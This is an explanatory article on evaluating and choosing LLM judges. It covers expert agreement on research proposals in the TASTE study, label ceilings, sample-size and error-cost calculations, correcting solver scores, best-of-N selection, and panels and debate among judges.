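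At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions to find out why. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

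Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. It rose further when the ratings differed by at least two points, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question and 79% for proposals that answered different ones. The final test uses only pairs that meet these conditions, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs.

The experts may still not have had enough time. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader estimated that they spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. This matches the paper's schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. The reader also objected that Fable used few tokens and had no web search, so neither the experts nor Fable could give a considered opinion.

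#### Is 60% better than guessing?

With 92 pairs, a judge whose choices are unrelated to the experts' preferences would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Fable's 60%, nearly two standard errors higher, was the best score among 19 models, but the best of 19 such judges would also score close to 60% on average. The other models were all within two standard errors of 50%, and the lowest scored about 41%.

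Some evidence suggests that Fable's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats. However, both formats used the same 92 pairs, so the two increases are not independent.

Baig and colleagues also tested models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but none could be distinguished from guessing. About half of all judges that guess would score below 50%, so a score in that range doesn't mean that a model's preferences are the reverse of the experts'.

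Part of the problem is that the models judged the wrong thing. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models still based 42% of their verdicts on that question, according to an analysis of the reasons they gave. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

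### Domain, rubric or unreliable labels?

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were judges in both Grayzel's test and TASTE. They matched the human pass/fail decision on about 85% of proofs, well above the 71.5% a judge would get by failing every proof. On research proposals, where guessing between two is right 50% of the time, neither model was distinguishable from guessing. Since both did well on proofs, a general weakness at judging can't explain their results on proposals.

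#### The labels

Unreliable labels lower any judge's score, but they explain only a small part of this gap. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is the one most experts would prefer on reflection, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For a = 0.77, q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match 87% of TASTE's labels. Fable's 60% is far below that, and would correspond to picking the better proposal 64% of the time. If the labels had come from the experts' first ratings, which agreed only 53% of the time, even a perfect judge would have scored only 62%.

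Proofs have better labels. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between graders in competitions where solutions either pass or fail, and the same formula gives a ceiling of 95%. The difference between 95% and 87% is much too small to explain scores near chance.

The formula assumes that a consensus exists. If two researchers disagree because one cares more about novelty and the other about practicality, it may be that neither proposal is better and one preference is just more common. The researchers' errors may also not be independent, because all ten came from two organizations. Shared views would raise their agreement without making the labels more correct.

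A judge can also agree with experts and still be wrong about research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by how their experiments turned out instead of by experts' opinions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human attempts with an estimated 2.3 times less computing. The task was to design experiments for a given problem, which is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so the result doesn't show that TASTE's experts were wrong.

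#### The rubric

The models scored low on proposals even with a rubric, so the lack of one can't be the main reason. The researchers' rubric raised Fable's score from 46% to 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 66% when Baig and colleagues added examples of experts' preferences, but Claude Opus 5 did worse with examples than with the rubric alone. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

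A rubric isn't essential for proofs either, since Gemini reached 87.7% in Naik and colleagues' test without a reference solution or a problem-specific marking scheme. The prompts included general instructions, but mathematicians also largely agree on what counts as a valid step, and models have seen that standard applied in many published proofs.

The kind of rubric probably matters more than whether there is one. PRBench's criteria divide an answer into points that a judge can mark as present or absent. Under TASTE's rubric, the judge compares a whole proposal with the typical work of a language model or of a full-time researcher. Two people can apply that standard carefully and still disagree, because it doesn't specify how to weigh an important question against a doubtful method.

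#### The domain

PRBench is also the best evidence against a simple divide between math and everything else, since its judge came close to expert agreement in finance and law. A more useful distinction may be whether the judge can reach a verdict from the material it is given. The text alone determines whether the seating proof misses a case and whether a legal answer mentions a relevant exception, but whether a proposed technique will generalize depends on the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Among the sources of expert disagreement that Baig and colleagues identified, questions of this last kind were the most common.

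The three kinds of test differ too much to settle the question. They used different judges, and agreement on single criteria may be high partly because many criteria are easy to judge. In a better experiment, experts would write specific criteria for each TASTE proposal, such as whether the design includes a control group, and the same models would judge both the criteria and the overall preference. If the models matched the experts on the criteria but not on the preference, their difficulty would be with predicting results and weighing strengths against weaknesses rather than with reading the proposals.

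## Choosing a judge for a set of tasks

A user can choose a judge in five steps: identify the task domains, collect labeled answers from the solvers the judge will grade, run the candidate judges under fixed settings, compare their grades answer by answer, and choose one based on price and how serious each kind of error would be.

### Domains and labeled answers

A domain is useful for choosing a judge only if the judge's task is much the same throughout it. Seating puzzles and pronoun questions therefore belong in separate domains, as do proofs and math problems with a known answer.

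JudgeBoard, the test by Bi and colleagues, shows how much a judge's accuracy can vary between task sets when it has no reference answer. On three categories of MATH, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Google's Gemma3-12B was right 73.6% of the time and Qwen3-14B 69.0%. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-14B led in balanced accuracy, 74% to 66%, though it caught only five more wrong answers than Gemma. On GPQA's physics questions, neither judge scored above 56%, because both accepted most answers, right or wrong. Someone who tested Qwen3-14B only on school science would badly overestimate how well it grades graduate-level physics.

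The labeled answers should come from the solvers that the judge will grade, since judges miss more errors when the solver is strong. They should also include enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge rejects them. If that rate is about 70%, measuring it with a standard error of 5 points takes 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 wrong answers. When a solver is right 90% of the time, a random sample would need about 840 answers to include that many. In math, a program can often label the answers with little effort, and the user can then keep all the wrong ones and a sample of the correct ones without distorting the true positive and true negative rates. For open arguments, people have to label the answers, so finding wrong ones takes much more work.

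### Fixed settings

Every candidate judge should grade the same answers against the same references, with the prompt and thinking budget that the user plans to use. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* combined ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the 60 judges graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, with the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives the average effect of changing one setting. The middle column shows the effect on leniency, the share of a judge's errors that mark a wrong answer correct.

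| Setting changed | Change in accuracy | Change in leniency | Verdicts that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 points | 23.2 points | 4.1% |
| Prompt detail | 0.4 points | 18.1 points | 2.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.0% |

The choice of model had the largest effect, mainly on whether errors were lenient or strict. The prompt also had a large effect on leniency. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were lenient, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Lowering the reasoning effort did no measurable harm, which fits the other evidence that a judge given the correct answer needs little reasoning.

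The judges' average accuracy of 96.5% is probably too high. When at least 90% of the 60 judges gave the same verdict on an answer, that verdict became the label. This method set 553 of the 600 labels, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct.

The same researchers found that no model was consistently best at a different task, rating how positive or toxic a sentence was. Across 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale, five models came first at least once for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. These rankings don't measure how well models grade math or logic puzzles, but they are a good reason not to choose a judge based on a test that used another prompt or scale.

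### How many answers a comparison needs

The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the difference is real. When two judges grade separate sets of answers, each judge needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

answers, where p is their average accuracy and d is the difference to detect. For a 10-point difference near 75% accuracy, n is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 294 answers per judge in each domain.

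The test can be smaller if both judges grade the same answers. If exactly one judge is right on a share q of the answers, the number needed is

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d².

With q = 0.20, this gives about 155 answers per domain. But if one judge is right 80% of the time, the other is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, q is 0.38 and the test needs about 296 answers. In that case, having both judges grade the same answers doesn't reduce the number each must grade.

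Having both judges grade the same answers can still save labeling work. When the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree. A user can run both judges on 155 unlabeled answers and label only the 31 or so on which they disagree. Those labels show which judge is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is or how many wrong answers it accepts.

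Showing that each of two judges is better in a different domain takes more answers than showing a lead in one domain, because the test has to confirm both leads. With 155 answers per domain and true leads of 10 points in opposite directions, the test has an 80% chance of confirming each lead but only a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of confirming both. Raising that to 80% takes about 200 answers per domain. A test with several answers to each question needs even more, since a judge that misreads a question may misgrade all the answers to it.

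Testing many candidates tends to inflate the winner's score. If ten judges all have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 80% on 155 answers by luck. The user should therefore retest the winner on new answers before relying on its score.

### What the errors cost

The most accurate judge isn't always the best choice, because one kind of error may do more harm than the other. If a solver is right with probability x, the expected cost of grading one answer is

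x(1 − TPR) · R + (1 − x)(1 − TNR) · A + price,

where R is the cost of rejecting a correct answer and A is the cost of accepting a wrong one.

Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 75% of wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 80% and rejects 95%. Both judges have the same price, and accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The table gives the expected loss from errors per answer, in units of R.

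| Judge | Math, solver 90% right | Reasoning, solver 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.170 | 0.530 |
| Strict | 0.205 | 0.220 |

The lenient judge is the better choice for math and the strict one for reasoning, even though each judge has the same error rates in both domains. Wrong answers are more common in reasoning, so the lenient judge's tendency to accept them causes more grading errors there.

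How much each kind of grading error matters depends on how the judge is used. When a judge filters a solver's attempts, rejecting a correct answer may only mean that the solver has to try again. In training, accepting a wrong answer usually does a lot of harm, because the solver learns from the accepted answers.

Price matters most when the candidates are close in accuracy. In Grayzel's test on proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 16 cents more per proof than GPT-OSS-120B. If an error costs $5, Opus is worth the extra money only if it prevents more than three errors per 100 proofs.

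### Correcting a solver's score

Uneven error rates can make a solver look better in one domain than in another. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time in both math and reasoning. The judge accepts 95% of correct and 5% of wrong math answers, and 90% of correct and 30% of wrong reasoning answers. The solver's apparent scores are then

math: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59
reasoning: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.66.

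The solver seems 7 points better at reasoning, but the whole gap comes from the judge. If y is the share of answers that the judge accepts, solving the same equation for the true accuracy x gives

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This formula gives (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.60 in math and (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.60 in reasoning. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

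The correction needs error rates from the same domain as the score. Applying the math rates to the reasoning score gives (0.66 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.68, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected 0.66.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the user measures the error rates on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each domain, and the judge then grades 400 new answers. The uncorrected scores have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Correction raises it to about 3 points in math and 6 in reasoning. The increase is larger in reasoning because the formula divides by Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which is 0.90 in math and 0.60 in reasoning.

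#### When a correction points the wrong way

Corrections are riskier when a user is comparing two solvers. Labeling is expensive, so the user may measure a judge's error rates on one solver's answers and apply them to both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The solvers were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

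| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 solved biology tasks better than Qwen, but both judges' raw scores ranked Qwen higher. The shared correction made this error much larger, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so a user would have been confident in the wrong conclusion.

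This is because, with shared error rates, the false positive rate cancels out when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, so the corrected lead is the raw lead divided by J. Dividing by a positive number smaller than 1 enlarges a lead but cannot reverse it. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers, and −12.7 / 0.38 is about −33, so the shared rates evidently came from Qwen's answers. On Gemma 3's answers, the same judge had a J of only 0.09, meaning it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

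Measuring the error rates separately for each solver removed the false confidence, but dividing by a J close to zero made the interval too wide to be useful. For Mistral Large in biology, it ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, was more stable. It starts from the solver's accuracy on the labeled answers and uses the judge only to adjust it:

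estimate = a + λ(y_new − y_labeled).

Here a is the share of labeled answers that are correct, and the two y terms are the shares of new and labeled answers that the judge accepts. The weight λ is small when the judge is poor. In the reasoning example above, λ would be about 0.64. If 62% of the labeled answers were correct and the judge accepted 68% of the labeled answers and 66% of the new ones, the estimate would be 62 − 0.64 × 2, or about 61%. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

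Fiedler recommends reporting J for each solver and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason not to use shared error rates, but they can also mislead when no clear difference appears. In math, the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. The evidence covers only two subjects and two small solvers, but the algebra applies to any pair of solvers.

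### Choosing among several answers

If the judge will pick the best of several answers to each question, the test should measure exactly that. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which might look acceptable. To measure how useful they were for choosing answers, Landesberg calculated

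recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks).

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

A judge's scores can correlate well with correctness just because the judge recognizes which questions are easy. Suppose it gives 90 to every answer to a simple equation and 60 to every answer to the seating puzzle. If solvers do better on the equation, the scores will correlate with correctness, but no one could use them to choose between the puzzle answers "Ruth" and "Ines". In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

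Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Pairwise judging reduced the ties and raised recovery from 21% to 61% in a test with 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But in a second test, where GPT-5 compared every pair among four answers, its recovery was 69%, below the 80% it reached by scoring each answer separately. That test had only 40 prompts, and its 80% is so far above the 21% in the main test that the two tests probably aren't comparable. It makes sense to try both methods on the task at hand.

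The problem also appears in math. On 512 MATH problems with 32 answers each, labeled right or wrong, the overall correlation was 0.38 and recovery was 30%. A user choosing a judge for both math and reasoning should measure recovery separately in each, using answers from the solver that will produce the candidates. Recovery isn't needed for ranking whole solvers, because errors on individual questions can average out.

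Scoring answers more than once can help a judge pick the best one. In a test with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer raised the share of prompts where the judge picked the best answer from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

### One judge, one per domain, or a panel

Using a separate judge for each domain helps only if the best judge in one domain is clearly worse in another. The table compares small judges by domain, using unweighted averages of Laddha and colleagues' results over the datasets in each domain.

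| Choice | Math | Science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 with ten-token verdicts throughout | 95.9% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| The best judge and budget for each domain | 96.6% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ten tokens in math and 8,192 elsewhere | 96.6% | 87.9% | 86.5% |

Choosing the best judge for each domain gains less than a point over using Phi-4 for everything. A single model with less than a third of Phi-4's parameters does almost as well if you change its thinking budget by domain. Avoiding a bad judge matters far more. Qwen2.5-7B matches Phi-4 in math, but with ten-token verdicts it falls 28 points behind in general reasoning.

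The gain can be larger when judges have no reference answer and differ more in their strengths. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in math, while a Skywork reward model did better at factuality. Using each where it was stronger would average 87% over the two domains, compared with 83% for Gemini alone.

Using a different judge in each domain makes scores harder to compare across domains, since a solver may score higher in one domain only because that domain's judge is more lenient. Within each domain, the same judge should still grade every solver.

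#### Why voting often adds little

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. But suppose that 10% of the answers fool every judge, as when all three skip the last clue of the seating puzzle and accept "Ines". If each judge is still right 80% of the time overall and the remaining errors are independent, the vote is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges could never raise this above 90%.

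Laddha and colleagues express the same limit as the variance of a panel's errors,

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 have the same variance as 1.15 independent judges.

Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and needed three times as many judge calls. All five judges were Phi-4 or Qwen3 models, which may have made shared errors more likely. Some of those apparent errors may also come from wrong labels, which voting can't fix. A user can check for shared errors using the judges' existing verdicts on labeled answers, because a three-judge vote is wrong exactly when at least two of the judges are wrong.

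Panels helped more with subjective ratings in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Averaging can cancel out errors when one model rates too high and another too low. For proofs, requiring a unanimous vote to accept means fewer bad proofs pass but more good ones are rejected.

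#### Choosing a panel for each answer

Instead of one fixed panel, a system can choose judges for each answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, do this with a system called Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten judges, they train a small model to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human's. The predictions use features such as the length, readability and topic of the text. The system then picks the K judges with the highest predicted reliability and calculates

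score = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ,

where sᵢ is a judge's score and rᵢ its predicted reliability.

Li and colleagues tested the system on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, with three quality criteria for each. It had the highest average agreement with people in all six cases, while the best single judge varied by case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether a summary was faithful to its source, but among the weakest at checking whether the summary was complete.

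A panel of judges can also be worse than one good judge. When ten judges rated whether an answer was supported by the retrieved documents, their plain average had a Kendall's tau of 0.58 with human scores, where 1 means both rank the answers in the same order. The best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.63, a fixed weighting learned from human scores reached 0.65, and Jury-on-Demand reached 0.68. Most of Jury-on-Demand's gain over the plain average therefore came from learning which judges to trust in general, rather than from choosing judges for each answer.

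Li and colleagues didn't test math or logic puzzles. The system also needs human scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. A user with few human scores would probably do better using them to compare single judges.

#### Letting judges debate

Bi and colleagues had several copies of one model judge the same answer, each told to reason in a different style. The copies then read each other's evaluations and could change their verdicts before deciding by majority vote. The researchers report results for three categories of MATH. In the table, the number before each arrow is the model's accuracy as a single judge, and the number after it is the debating copies' accuracy.

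| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 → 77.9% | 69.2 → 93.8% | 71.1 → 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 → 76.3% | 63.1 → 90.0% | 66.7 → 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 → 76.3% | 73.8 → 90.0% | 74.4 → 84.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4 → 70.0% | 79.2 → 72.3% | 76.1 → 71.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.3 → 64.2% | 74.6 → 72.3% | 74.4 → 79.4% |
| Phi-4 | 67.4 → 64.2% | 70.8 → 66.9% | 70.6 → 72.8% |

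Debate made the Qwen3 models more accurate in all three categories but made Gemma3-12B and Phi-4 each less accurate in two. It also changed which model was the better choice, since Gemma3-12B beat Qwen3-14B as a single judge but fell far behind it in debate. Bi and colleagues note that the Qwen3-14B group beat the best larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Calculated from the percentages, the lead was seven answers out of 500.

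Laddha and colleagues found the opposite with a similar method. All seven of their debates scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below the strongest participant alone. Debate lowered the score of three copies of Qwen3-4B from 87.8% to 87.0%, although the same model gained at least 10 points in each of Bi and colleagues' categories.

Debate also lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy, from 65.5% to 63.0%, so lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this. A more likely reason is that Laddha and colleagues' judges had the reference answer, so a debate could add little beyond a confident verdict that might be wrong. Without a reference answer, one copy may find a calculation error that the others missed. However, Bi and colleagues don't report a majority vote among the same copies without debate, so some or all of the improvement may come from asking several times rather than from the debate.
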